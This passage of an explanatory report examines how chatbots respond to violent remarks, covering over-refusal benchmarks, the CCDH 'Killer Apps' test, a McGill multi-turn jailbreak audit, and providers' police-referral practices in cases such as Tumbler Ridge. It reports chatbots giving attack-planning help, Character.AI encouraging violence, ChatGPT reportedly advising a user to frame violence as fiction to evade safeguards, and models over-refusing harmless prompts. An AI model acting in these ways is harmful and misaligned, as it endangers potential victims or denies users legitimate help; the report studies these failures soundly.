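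Cui and colleagues used language models to produce far more prompts for *OR-Bench* (2024). Some models rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and others filtered the results. The final set had about 80,000 of these prompts, including a harder set of about 1,000, plus 600 harmful ones as a check. The models that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too, so many developers had apparently made their models safer by making them more likely to refuse anything that sounded alarming.

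These scores are mostly out of date because they describe models from 2023 and 2024. Both benchmarks also consist of requests, while the remark about the boss is a statement. A model could pass either test and still respond to a joke about meetings with three paragraphs on workplace violence, because a count of refusals wouldn't include that reply.

The newest large tests of how chatbots handle violent or otherwise harmful requests don't measure how often chatbots refuse requests they should answer. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) deliberately left over-refusal out of *Online Harms AI Audit*. They argue that competition largely corrects it, because a product that refuses too much loses customers to one that doesn't, while a company rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms someone.

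This argument is reasonable when applied to crime writers, who will notice a refusal and can try another service. It's weaker for someone who confides in a chatbot, gets a stock refusal and may then stop confiding in anyone. Companies that face lawsuits over violence also have a strong reason to refuse more, which counters the commercial pressure that Steel and colleagues describe.

### How often do chatbots help a would-be attacker?

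The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online harm, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. CCDH published the results as *Killer Apps* in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The 18 scenarios were set in the United States and Ireland. The security industry association ASIS reports that the prompts included clues to the user's outlook, such as racist or antisemitic remarks, which the chatbots could have taken into account.

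Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time. Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks* gives overall rates of roughly 75% for practical help and 12% for discouraging violence.

Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses, and often added a crisis line when it refused. If the overall figure gives each chatbot equal weight, Claude accounts for well over half of all the discouragement, and the other nine discouraged the user in about 5% of their responses. Snapchat's My AI usually refused but did not reliably discourage the user. Evidently, a company can train a model to refuse to help without also training it to try to change the user's mind.

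IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven test cases. Playing along in this way is worse than giving practical help. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, said that the requests should have met with "an immediate and total refusal". That is right for the practical help the testers wanted, but total refusal would be a poor rule for the whole conversation, since Claude's best replies in the test also tried to talk the user out of violence.

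OpenAI objected to the method, and the rate of assistance depends heavily on what counts as help. A slide summary by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety programme, gives as examples information on where to buy weapons and which do most harm, and maps of schools and political offices. A school map is public, and giving one is harmless in most conversations. It is much less likely to be harmless after a string of hateful remarks, which is presumably why the researchers included them. A chatbot that missed these clues made a different mistake from one that recognised them and helped anyway, but both would raise the rate of assistance.

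The test also included no harmless users, so a chatbot that refused to discuss anything would have scored best. The models are a year old, and several companies made changes after seeing the results. The percentages are from late 2025 and may be very different from what the same products would score now.

Steel and colleagues at McGill University used newer models and a harsher method in an audit published in June 2026. They ran 420 attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. Each attack was a conversation of several messages designed to get the product to write something harmful. In 145 of them, or 35%, the product wrote the harmful content in full.

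They tested three of the products through both the consumer app and the API, which other companies use to build on a model. Meta AI had no public API at the time.

| Product | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded in the consumer product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | Low |
| Meta AI | Not tested | 5% |

Almost none of these products is therefore close to the 35% average. Steel and colleagues take Claude's result as proof that the differences come from design choices rather than a technical limit. They are more careful about ChatGPT, because the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they reached through the API. They can't tell whether the app's extra protections or the different model made the app safer.

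Meta AI ranked near the bottom of the CCDH test and near the top of the McGill audit. The tests were months apart and posed different problems, so it's hard to say how much the product improved. In the McGill audit, Meta AI relied on a classifier that blocked harmful requests before the model could reply. Steel and colleagues call this blunt but effective. It also means the user gets a flat refusal, with nothing calming from the model.

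The attacks behind the McGill figures imitated someone working hard to get round the safeguards. They covered six categories of harm from a Canadian bill, including content that leads children to hurt themselves. The figures don't measure how chatbots treat angry people, and the user who sent the ex-partner message may only want to be heard.

### Does it help to let people vent?

Many people believe that anger builds up like steam and that venting it makes a violent outburst less likely, an idea psychologists call catharsis theory. If it's true, the chatbot should encourage the user to say everything they feel, including any violent wishes.

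Brad Bushman tested the idea in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002). He had 600 students write an essay, then angered them with an insulting evaluation that supposedly came from another participant. One group hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them. A second group hit it while thinking about getting fit, and a third sat quietly. Everyone could then punish the critic with blasts of loud noise.

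The students who had thought about the critic while punching were the angriest afterwards and the most aggressive with the noise. Those who had sat quietly for a couple of minutes instead of venting were the least aggressive.

Kjærvik and Bushman pooled 154 studies with more than 10,000 participants in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (2024). Arousal means how worked up the body is, with signs such as a fast heartbeat. Activities that lower it, such as deep breathing, meditation and relaxation exercises, reduced anger by a fair amount, about 0.63 of a standard deviation. Activities that raise it, such as hitting a bag or jogging, had an average effect close to zero, though results varied a lot and some forms of exercise reduced anger.

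Applying these findings to a chat takes some guesswork, because typing to a chatbot is different from punching a bag. The likely danger is that the user keeps rehearsing the anger. The user describes what the former partner did, the chatbot agrees that it was unforgivable, and the user tells it again with more detail and stronger words. A chatbot can keep this going for hours, while a friend would eventually get tired or change the subject.

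The chatbot can discuss the same events in a calmer way. It can let the user tell the story once, name the feeling, and then suggest something to calm the user down, such as taking a few slow breaths, drinking a glass of water, waiting until morning to send her any message, or calling a friend. It can also ask what the user needs to sort out this week, such as when they will see the children. This still takes the anger seriously, and it gives the user something to think about besides her.

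Calming the user helps less after the gun message. The people in the experiments were angry at the time, whereas the Secret Service found that attacks on public figures usually grew out of an idea that had developed over weeks or longer. Someone who has bought a weapon and picked a day may already be calm. Slow breathing won't remove the plan, so the chatbot also has to argue against it and urge the user to put distance between themselves and the gun.

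### Does an explicit warning deter people?

A warning could work by making the user think about the consequences, or just by interrupting them. It could also humiliate an angry person and make things worse, or lead them to switch to an unmonitored service. Little is known about which of these happens most often.

A Twitter experiment offers some indirect evidence that a warning can change what people write. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico found that users who were prompted to reconsider before posting something offensive posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. But offensive tweets harm people who read them, while a violent remark to a chatbot harms nobody directly. If a warning makes chatbot users type fewer threats, it may have prevented violence or only hidden the signs of it.

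The tests of 2026 can't settle the matter either, because the messages came from researchers or their software, not from people who were actually angry. OpenAI will soon have better evidence. When ChatGPT closes a conversation because someone seems fixated on violence, the closure acts as a strong warning. OpenAI could check whether those users calm down, return to the same subject or stop using ChatGPT, though its data wouldn't show what users did after they left. Its October announcement, as Bot Mutiny notes, gave no figures for chats closed or accounts paused.

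A warning also has to be true. The model usually has no information about whether staff will read the chat, so it shouldn't write that the police are on their way or promise that everything will stay private. It can accurately write that the company may review conversations about hurting people. In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, hadad (2026) argues for similarly plain refusals, in which the system stops, tells the user that it can't continue, and leaves any ban or report to the provider.

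Warning the user after the boss remark is a mistake, even if the warning is accurate. After the ex-partner message, stating a limit about her safety ("I won't help with anything that would hurt her") seems better than mentioning surveillance, because it gives the user less reason to hide what they are thinking. The gun message is the hardest to judge, because a user who learns that someone may be reading might drop the plan, or might close the chat and act sooner.

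## How does a remark get from the chat to the police?

OpenAI's automated systems scan the conversation separately, whatever the chatbot replies. In its April 2026 statement on community safety, OpenAI described the next steps in enough detail to follow the ex-partner message through them.

### How OpenAI handles a flagged conversation

Besides classifiers and blocklists, the scanning systems use hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already listed as harmful. They also use reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering and can take a whole exchange into account.

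Hash-matching can't catch the ex-partner message, because the user has only just written it. A blocklist containing the word "kill" would catch it, but would also catch the boss remark. A classifier or a reasoning model is more likely to tell them apart, especially if it can see the user's other conversations. OpenAI points out that some risks only become clear over time, when messages that look harmless separately form a pattern.

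OpenAI has to choose how suspicious a conversation must look before the system flags it. This cut-off matters as much as the referral threshold, because staff can't refer a conversation they never see. Shortly after the Tumbler Ridge attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, promised Canada's AI minister in a letter dated 26 February 2026 that the company would periodically reassess its cut-offs for violent activity. She did not say what the cut-offs were.

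Once the system flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context. OpenAI limits what reviewers can access, has them work in secure systems and requires them to keep what they read confidential. The reviewer judges whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. Those judgments can differ. Somebody who gets ChatGPT to write a threatening letter to a neighbour has broken the rules, even if they would never attack him. The user who wrote the ex-partner message hasn't asked ChatGPT for anything, and it's debatable whether confiding a wish to kill counts as using a chatbot for threats, but the woman may still be in real danger.

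OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are vague about what happens to users who break them. Those users may lose access or "experience other penalties", which could cover anything from a paused account to a visit from the police.

A reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case up or give it a lower priority. If reviewers are as short of time as the Pulitzer Center reported, giving it a lower priority could amount to dismissing it.

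OpenAI reserves a deeper investigation for a limited number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators assess the overall risk using structured criteria, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. For the ex-partner message, the investigators would presumably look for earlier chats about her address, her routine or a weapon. OpenAI's statement doesn't give the criteria, so an outsider can't tell how investigators would weigh a broken court order against the lack of a date.

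The case can end in a dismissal, a ban, a referral to the police, or both a ban and a referral. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban but describes no appeal against a referral. Banned users can tell when their account stops working, but users referred to the police may not know there is anything to object to until an officer arrives.

Bans are also hard to enforce. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who open a new account after a ban, but it missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. According to O'Leary, the company discovered that account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. She promised that the company would improve its detection of people who evade bans and prioritize those who pose the highest risk.

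Speed matters too if the danger is immediate. OpenAI aims to finish its Trusted Contact reviews within an hour, but its April statement gives no comparable target for threats against other people. The statement also does not specify whether the police receive the whole conversation, selected messages or only a summary.

### How the referral threshold changed

OpenAI's public wording on its threshold for reporting to the police has shifted in emphasis from plans towards risks. The August 2025 notice and the April 2026 statement describe the threshold directly. O'Leary's letter describes the version in use by February 2026 and the earlier judgment about the Tumbler Ridge account.

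| When the wording applied | What would justify a referral | What else OpenAI said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025, as described later | "credible and imminent planning" | Reviewers found none, so OpenAI banned the account without telling the police |
| August 2025 | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | OpenAI "may" refer the case |
| February 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk" | The user need not have discussed target, means and timing |
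| April 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates such a risk |

Some of the differences may only be in wording. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer a case, while the April statement sounds more like a commitment. The April statement also omits the words "serious physical", but it is about violence throughout, so it probably doesn't mean that OpenAI now reports minor harm. The company does seem to refer cases other than planned killings. When it announced its 200 referrals, it linked to two news stories as examples, and Rijo notes that one of them was about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

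More importantly, O'Leary presented the new criteria as more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence but could still be about to commit it. If reviewers had to find all three in the chat, a user could avoid a referral by leaving one out, even unintentionally. OpenAI hasn't published the old criteria in full, so it isn't certain that reviewers required all three.

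The newer criteria could change the decision on the ex-partner message. It has a target but no weapon or date, so a reviewer looking for a plan wouldn't find one. Under the newer criteria, the reviewer can give more weight to the rest of the user's history. If earlier chats show that the user sits outside the ex-partner's flat most evenings, has stopped going to work and keeps writing that there is nothing left to lose, the reviewer could refer the case without knowing how or when the user might attack.

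This is closer to how threat assessors work, since they look at behaviour as well as the wording of a threat. It also gives the reviewer much more discretion. Two reviewers with a checklist should usually agree on whether a chat mentions a gun, but they could easily disagree on whether a miserable, obsessive user is about to become violent. The user also has no way of knowing which remarks will count.

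"Imminent" has also become harder to interpret. If the user gives no date, the reviewer has to infer from other signs that violence is close. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account about eight months before the attack, yet O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it were discovered today. Perhaps a reviewer using the new criteria would have expected an attack within days and been wrong about the timing, or perhaps OpenAI no longer takes "imminent" literally. Its April phrase, "potential risk of imminent and credible violence", is consistent with both explanations.

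O'Leary also answered with the benefit of hindsight. After eight deaths, a company could hardly tell a government that it would make the same decision again. Her assurance would be stronger if OpenAI had given reviewers the old conversations, mixed with similar ones from harmless users, and reported how many they would refer to the police. Nothing in the letter indicates that it did.

She said OpenAI's work with mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts began "several months" earlier, so the company had apparently started revising its criteria before the attack. She didn't mention reviewing accounts it had already banned, and a broader threshold doesn't affect old cases unless someone reopens them.

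According to the letter, OpenAI also agreed, at the ministers' request, to set up direct contacts with Canadian police so that referrals would reach them quickly. It promised to keep revising its criteria with the Canadian government and experts. Both promises are useful, but a direct line to the police only saves time after OpenAI has decided to refer a case, so it can't make up for the delay when a flagged conversation waits days for a reviewer.

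### Why self-harm follows a different route

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

Privacy can't be the whole explanation, because the ex-partner message is just as private. The cases also differ in who is in danger. The former partner can't protect herself from a threat she has never heard of, whereas a suicidal user is part of the conversation and can respond to an offer of help. Police may also be the wrong people to send to someone in despair, particularly if they confided in a chatbot because they didn't want anyone to come to their home.

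OpenAI still seems not to refer adults to the police when they are at risk of hurting only themselves. In April 2026, it again gave harm to others as its ground for notifying the police. It said that users at risk of hurting themselves are offered support and that, in the most serious cases, ChatGPT directs them to emergency help. But OpenAI had written in August that it was "currently" not referring these cases, which is weaker than a promise, and it didn't repeat that sentence in April.

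Some conversations involve a risk of both self-harm and harm to others. If a user writes that they will kill a former partner and then themselves, the threat to the partner puts the conversation under the rules on harm to others, and treating it only as a suicide risk would be a serious mistake. So reviewers need to look for danger to other people even when the system has flagged a conversation for self-harm.

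### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI was already considering alerts to friends and relatives in August 2025. One idea was a button that would let a distressed user message or call a saved contact, with suggested wording for starting the conversation. Another was to let users agree in advance that ChatGPT could contact someone on their behalf in severe cases. The Trusted Contact feature follows the second idea.

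Extending the feature from self-harm to threats against other people would be awkward. A friend might calm down the user who wrote the message about the ex-partner, or might take the user's side and help find her. The contact could even be the person under threat, if the user chose her before the relationship ended.

OpenAI's Parental Controls, introduced in autumn 2025, let parents link their account to their teenager's. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or push notification if its automated system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The notification includes only the information parents need to keep their teenager safe.

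These alerts initially concerned distress, but in July 2026 OpenAI extended them to bans over violence. Bot Mutiny reports that the company is working on another alert for when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence. This would reach parents before a ban, but it would also reach more parents whose child had only been writing horror stories.

An alert goes out only if a parent has linked an account. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced that users would automatically get a version with stronger protections if its system estimates they are under 18 or they give their age as 13 to 17. Adults the system misjudges can prove their age through an outside verification company, Constantin reports. But putting a teenager in the stricter version doesn't tell OpenAI who the parents are. A 15-year-old with no linked parent could lose an account over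 violent messages without anyone at home finding out.

A parent can lock up a gun, talk to the school, or recognise a line from the child's favourite film more easily than OpenAI or a distant police force can. Alerting a parent is therefore often a better first step than a referral to the police when the danger isn't immediate. It is a poor first step if the child has threatened the parent, or is angry because the parent is violent.

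### What other providers disclose

Much less is public about how Anthropic decides when to call the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a technology commentator describes two referrals the company made about six weeks apart. According to the arrest report for the later one, in Florida, automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them because they were so severe, and Anthropic reported them to the police. This sequence is much like OpenAI's.

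In the earlier referral, Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday about a conversation from the previous Friday afternoon, and banned the account. A spokesperson said the safeguards process had worked as intended. That may be true, but more than three days is a long delay if the danger is imminent. Anthropic has published no time limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether it considers this delay normal, or whether the system was slow to flag the chat or staff were slow to decide.

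Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's policies for describing what the company may do but not who decides, how fast, or at what threshold. He doesn't argue that the company should have kept quiet in either case. The policies also don't explain what happens to conversations that staff read and decide not to report, and this omission may matter most to users. If reviewers dismiss far more chats than they refer, most people whose chats staff have read will never hear from the police or Anthropic.

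*AI Accomplices?*, by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, looks for the same chain of decisions. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it on 23 November 2026. According to Brinsa, the paper examines what Anthropic, Meta and Baidu, the Chinese company that makes the chatbot Ernie, publish about violent content. Most of the known referrals and nearly all the published procedures come from the United States, so Baidu adds a provider from outside that group.

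In an earlier study, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) compared the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek with what the companies' chatbots wrote about user safety. None of the four websites identified anyone on the staff, in management or on the board who was accountable for responsible AI. So a user who thinks one of these companies has misread a joke may not know whom to hold responsible.

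In December 2025, Aaronson and Moreno found public policies on self-harm and hate speech at Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, but found neither at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. xAI's framework for managing risk concentrated on severe, large-scale harm to people, property and society. It gave little detail on protecting individual users, so a threat against one former partner could easily fall outside it.

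These findings are a year old and come from a study of users' rights and welfare in general, so they don't establish whether Google or xAI has a private procedure for calling the police. They do show that a company can publish a good deal about safety without explaining how staff would handle a threat. Google's technical documents, for example, covered child safety, harmful content and its ethics reviews, but they wouldn't help a user work out when a violent remark might lead to a referral.

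Meta's terms mention contacting law enforcement as one of several options, so the company is free to act, but users have little idea when it will.

Users can't fill these gaps by asking the chatbot. Aaronson and Moreno asked chatbots about safety procedures, but caution that chatbots aren't designed to give verified information about their own systems. If Claude or Gemini tells a user that nobody will read the chat, that assurance is only generated text, and the company's staff may still read the chat.

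### Why government requests are not referrals

Providers have published figures on their dealings with the police for years, but these mostly count requests, where an investigator who already has a suspect or a case asks the company for data. In a referral, the company contacts the police first, possibly about someone officers have never heard of.

OpenAI divides the requests it receives for user data into three kinds. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, are for account details like a name, an email address or payment information. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for what the user typed or uploaded and what ChatGPT produced. Emergency requests come from the police without the usual legal process, and OpenAI may answer them if it believes disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

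The figures for the second half of 2025 include how often OpenAI handed over data. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of requests for the first half of 2026.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected | Received, January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

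Total requests rose from 309 to 794, possibly because ChatGPT had more users or because investigators realised how much people tell it. The figures don't show how many requests were related to violence, since a fraud investigator's request for a user's payment details counts the same as a murder detective's request.

OpenAI handed over data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests in 2025. It doesn't explain the other nine, but it may have judged that they weren't real emergencies, or it may have had no relevant data. A company that discloses data once in half a year in response to urgent police requests can still make hundreds of referrals on its own initiative, so the number of emergency disclosures can't be used to estimate the number of referrals.

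A single case can involve both a referral and a request. OpenAI might give the police a few alarming messages, and a detective might then get a warrant for the rest of the account. The warrant would appear in the figures as a content request, and nothing would show that OpenAI's tip had prompted it. Adding requests and referrals together would count such a case twice.

OpenAI also publishes a count of the reports it makes itself about child exploitation. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 of these, about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. OpenAI can evidently count its reports exactly when it has a standard channel for them, so "over 200" is an oddly loose figure for its referrals about violence, which are far fewer.

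Still, OpenAI appears to be the only one of these providers to have published a total for its referrals to the police. It reported two hundred in one quarter, slightly more than two a day, in its October announcement rather than in its regular transparency statistics. Rijo points out that it didn't name the countries or agencies involved, or separate threats against particular people from broader plots. It also gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether referrals have risen sharply. Anthropic's two known cases came to light through police documents that reached the press.

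OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026, and the company plans another every six months. It has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples. The number of conversations that staff review would be especially useful, because it would show what share they refer to the police. Two hundred referrals would be most of the conversations reviewed if staff had read 300, but almost none if they had read 300,000.

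## What has happened when providers kept silent and when they reported?

OpenAI's staff disagreed about the Tumbler Ridge account months before the attack. In June 2025 the company's systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees read the conversations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended telling the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

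A spokesperson later said the leaders had applied a "higher threshold", which Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* describes as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The worried employees thought they had found almost exactly that. The main difference is the word "credible", so the two sides may have agreed on the rule but disagreed about whether this user was serious. OpenAI has since loosened the rule, but that doesn't settle such a disagreement, and the leaders can still overrule the reviewers.

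OpenAI banned the account and kept the conversations. The user then opened a second account, which the company failed to notice.

On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, where she killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, with information about her use of ChatGPT.

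The public learned of the earlier ban about ten days later, when the Wall Street Journal reported it, followed by other outlets including Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's managers to Ottawa, and O'Leary disclosed the second account in a letter to him. But BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* notes that OpenAI had not shown the public or the government what the user wrote or how ChatGPT replied. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said he had deliberately not asked, to avoid compromising the police investigation. Politicians were therefore judging OpenAI's June 2025 decision without the evidence OpenAI had.

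In a letter to the town dated 23 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the account. The letter made no specific commitments and didn't mention that employees had wanted to report the user. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The Next Web argues that OpenAI had no need to apologise for its detection because it worked, but the detection worked only for the first account and failed for the second.

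In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published details of the alleged conversations. According to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (The Canadian Press, 2026), the chatbot vividly described how effective a gun would be in a classroom. It also reportedly advised the user to present violent scenarios as fiction to get round its safeguards. If this is accurate, the model failed to refuse, regardless of what the staff should have done afterwards.

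That summary doesn't make clear which account the exchanges came from, so the employees who reviewed the first account may never have seen them. If they did see chats presented as fiction, they too may have reasonably thought the user was writing a story.

### Could a referral have prevented the attack?

Nobody can know, because OpenAI never made the report. But it's possible to work out roughly what the police would have gained from one.

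Associated Press reports that the attacker had a history of mental-health contacts with police, but not how many there were or what officers did about them. OpenAI had her chats about gun violence and presumably didn't know about those contacts. A referral would have let police consider the chats together with her history. Talk of shootings that looks like fantasy on its own is more worrying when officers have already dealt with the same person in a crisis.

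Officers could then have visited the home, asked about guns and talked to the family. The attacker's mother might have told them things that were in neither the chats nor the police records, and she might have learned from them what her child had been writing. The police could also have involved health services. None of this would have required a criminal charge.

The police could hardly have held someone for eight months over a conversation. The Next Web leaves open whether the RCMP would have acted on a report, and whether Canadian law would have let officers intervene on the basis of ChatGPT conversations. A visit might have ended with a teenager explaining that the conversation was only a story. Even if a visit had gone well, its effect would have had to last from the summer until the following February.

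A referral would not have closed the second account either. If OpenAI had found that account, its reviewers would have known that a user banned over violence had come back, and they could have read what she was writing there. Persistence is one of the few warning signs a provider can see for itself. Missing the second account may have mattered as much as deciding not to call the police, depending on what she wrote there.

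A referral in June 2025 would have given the police a chance to intervene, but nobody can say how good a chance, so it would be going too far to say that it would have saved eight lives. It's still reasonable to criticise the leaders for deciding against a referral, since some of the people who had read the chats wanted to report them.

### A report that other evidence confirmed

In spring 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Palm Beach County, Florida, wrote to ChatGPT over about two months about a woman who had left him in March. The fullest account used here is *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, which relies on the Palm Beach Post and the arrest warrant. The man first discussed the relationship, then his messages became more violent. He wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month, and that if he couldn't have her, nobody would. He described approaching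 her with flowers and, if she refused to come back, shooting her and then himself. He also told ChatGPT that she didn't know about the threats.

OpenAI reported the conversations after they were flagged and staff reviewed them, and the FBI passed the records to the county sheriff's office about six days before the arrest. Detectives there also had evidence beyond the chats. The woman had blocked the man's number, but he kept calling and texting her from temporary ones. The detectives compared the chats with screenshots of his texts to her, found they matched closely, and concluded the threat was credible. She described him to them as erratic, jealous and controlling. She had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid of how he would react in person.

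Deputies arrested him on 29 May. The article doesn't give a date for OpenAI's report, so we can't tell how long the company took to report him. If he was writing in May when he mentioned the end of the month, the arrest came two days before his deadline.

He spent two days in custody and was released on $100,000 bail. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to stalking, making written or electronic threats, and using a communications device to commit a felony. The judge withheld adjudication, meaning the court accepted his guilt without formally convicting him, and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. He may not contact the woman or own a gun, and he must complete a domestic violence course and a mental-health assessment.

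His case resembles the ex-partner message, but with the missing information supplied. He had a target, a date, a method and a grievance, and he kept returning to the idea for weeks. He apparently lacked the means, since his lawyer said he didn't have a gun, and that makes it harder to say whether he would have killed her. But the referral was useful even if the shooting was a fantasy, because he was already stalking her, which was a crime in itself.

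### Two people who told Claude they had a gun

Anthropic gave the San Francisco police much less information. A Claude user had written that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic told officers that the user meant to kill its employees, according to the police report that Brinsa describes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. The man told the San Francisco Standard, the local news site that broke the story, that he had been joking. When the Standard published the story on 4 September 2026, he had not been arrested or charged.

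The reporter Boguslaw notes in The American Prospect that, according to the Standard, Anthropic cited its internal policy in refusing to show the police the messages. Officers therefore had only the company's description of what the man had written. According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, Anthropic said that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". That is a much bigger threat than targeting one executive. He may have written both, but the officers couldn't check.

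A company that reports a threat to the police should probably include at least the threat itself and the messages around it. Sharing as little as possible protects the user's privacy, and the police can still ask a court for the full conversation, but officers have to decide what to do before then. A joke differs from a plan mostly in tone and context. If the man had written ten furious messages about a bug in his code before the one about the rifle, the officers would want to know that.

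Sources disagree about when this happened. Brinsa places the chat in August, about six weeks before a similar one in Florida, which makes it August 2026. Common Dreams puts Anthropic's call to the police a year earlier. The Standard could have obtained the police report within weeks or after a year, so its publication date fits either account. August 2026 seems somewhat more likely. In October, Downing (2026) counted at least three such conversations that had reached police "since August" in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*.

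In the Florida case, a 30-year-old woman in Lee County wrote to Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026 that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office right now. About 20 hours later she wrote, "This is 100% last chance I'm done", and claimed that she had got a new gun that day (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*).

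Anthropic's reviewers judged the threat credible and reported it. She had said "now" in her first message and then done nothing, which a reviewer could take as a sign that she was venting. But she repeated the threat the next night and mentioned a new gun, which is more worrying than a single threat.

Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and court records show that she was charged with a felony on 30 September. The sheriff told a local television station that she used AI like a "diary". *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, where a defendant normally enters a plea, for 2 November.

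TechSpot's detailed account of the arrest, *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026), doesn't mention deputies finding a gun. If the woman had none, her messages would be much weaker evidence of a plan, although they could still be illegal. If she had a new gun, the diary explanation would be less reassuring, because people also write down what they intend to do.

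### A joke that brought the police to a flat in South Korea

On 24 November 2026 a man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul, lost his temper with Claude. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) reports that he threatened to come to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, and to ship explosives there as freight. Anthropic sent the messages and his account information to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. They traced him through his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

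Officers arrived at his flat at about 11 a.m. on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby. They found no explosives. He told them he had been angry about Claude's answers and "was just swearing at it as a joke" (Moon, 2026, *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude*). The officers decided he was not a danger and ended the investigation on the spot.

Moon also reported that the police were still considering whether the man could be charged. By the next day, the police had told the news agency AFP that the case was closed. New Vision published AFP's report as *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

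This looks like a false positive, and it began with a remark much like the one about the boss. The man was annoyed with a product and threatened its makers from across the Pacific. But he named a target and a method, and a company can't easily ignore a bomb threat. A quick visit by two local officers would have been a fairly reasonable way to check. Sending a tactical unit made it a much bigger event for him, and probably for his neighbours.

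### Speed and evidence in the four referrals

The four referrals took different routes and left the police with very different evidence.

| Place | Known delay | What police received | Support from outside the chat | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palm Beach County | About six days between the FBI's hand-over and the arrest | Chat records | His texts and the woman's account | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
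| San Francisco | More than three days from chat to report | A description, without the messages | None made public | No arrest or charge by 4 September 2026 |
| Lee County | Four days from the first message to the charge | The woman's statements | None made public | Felony charge, arraignment set for 2 November |
| Namyangju | Eight days from chat to visit | The messages and account information | None, and police found no explosives | Case closed |

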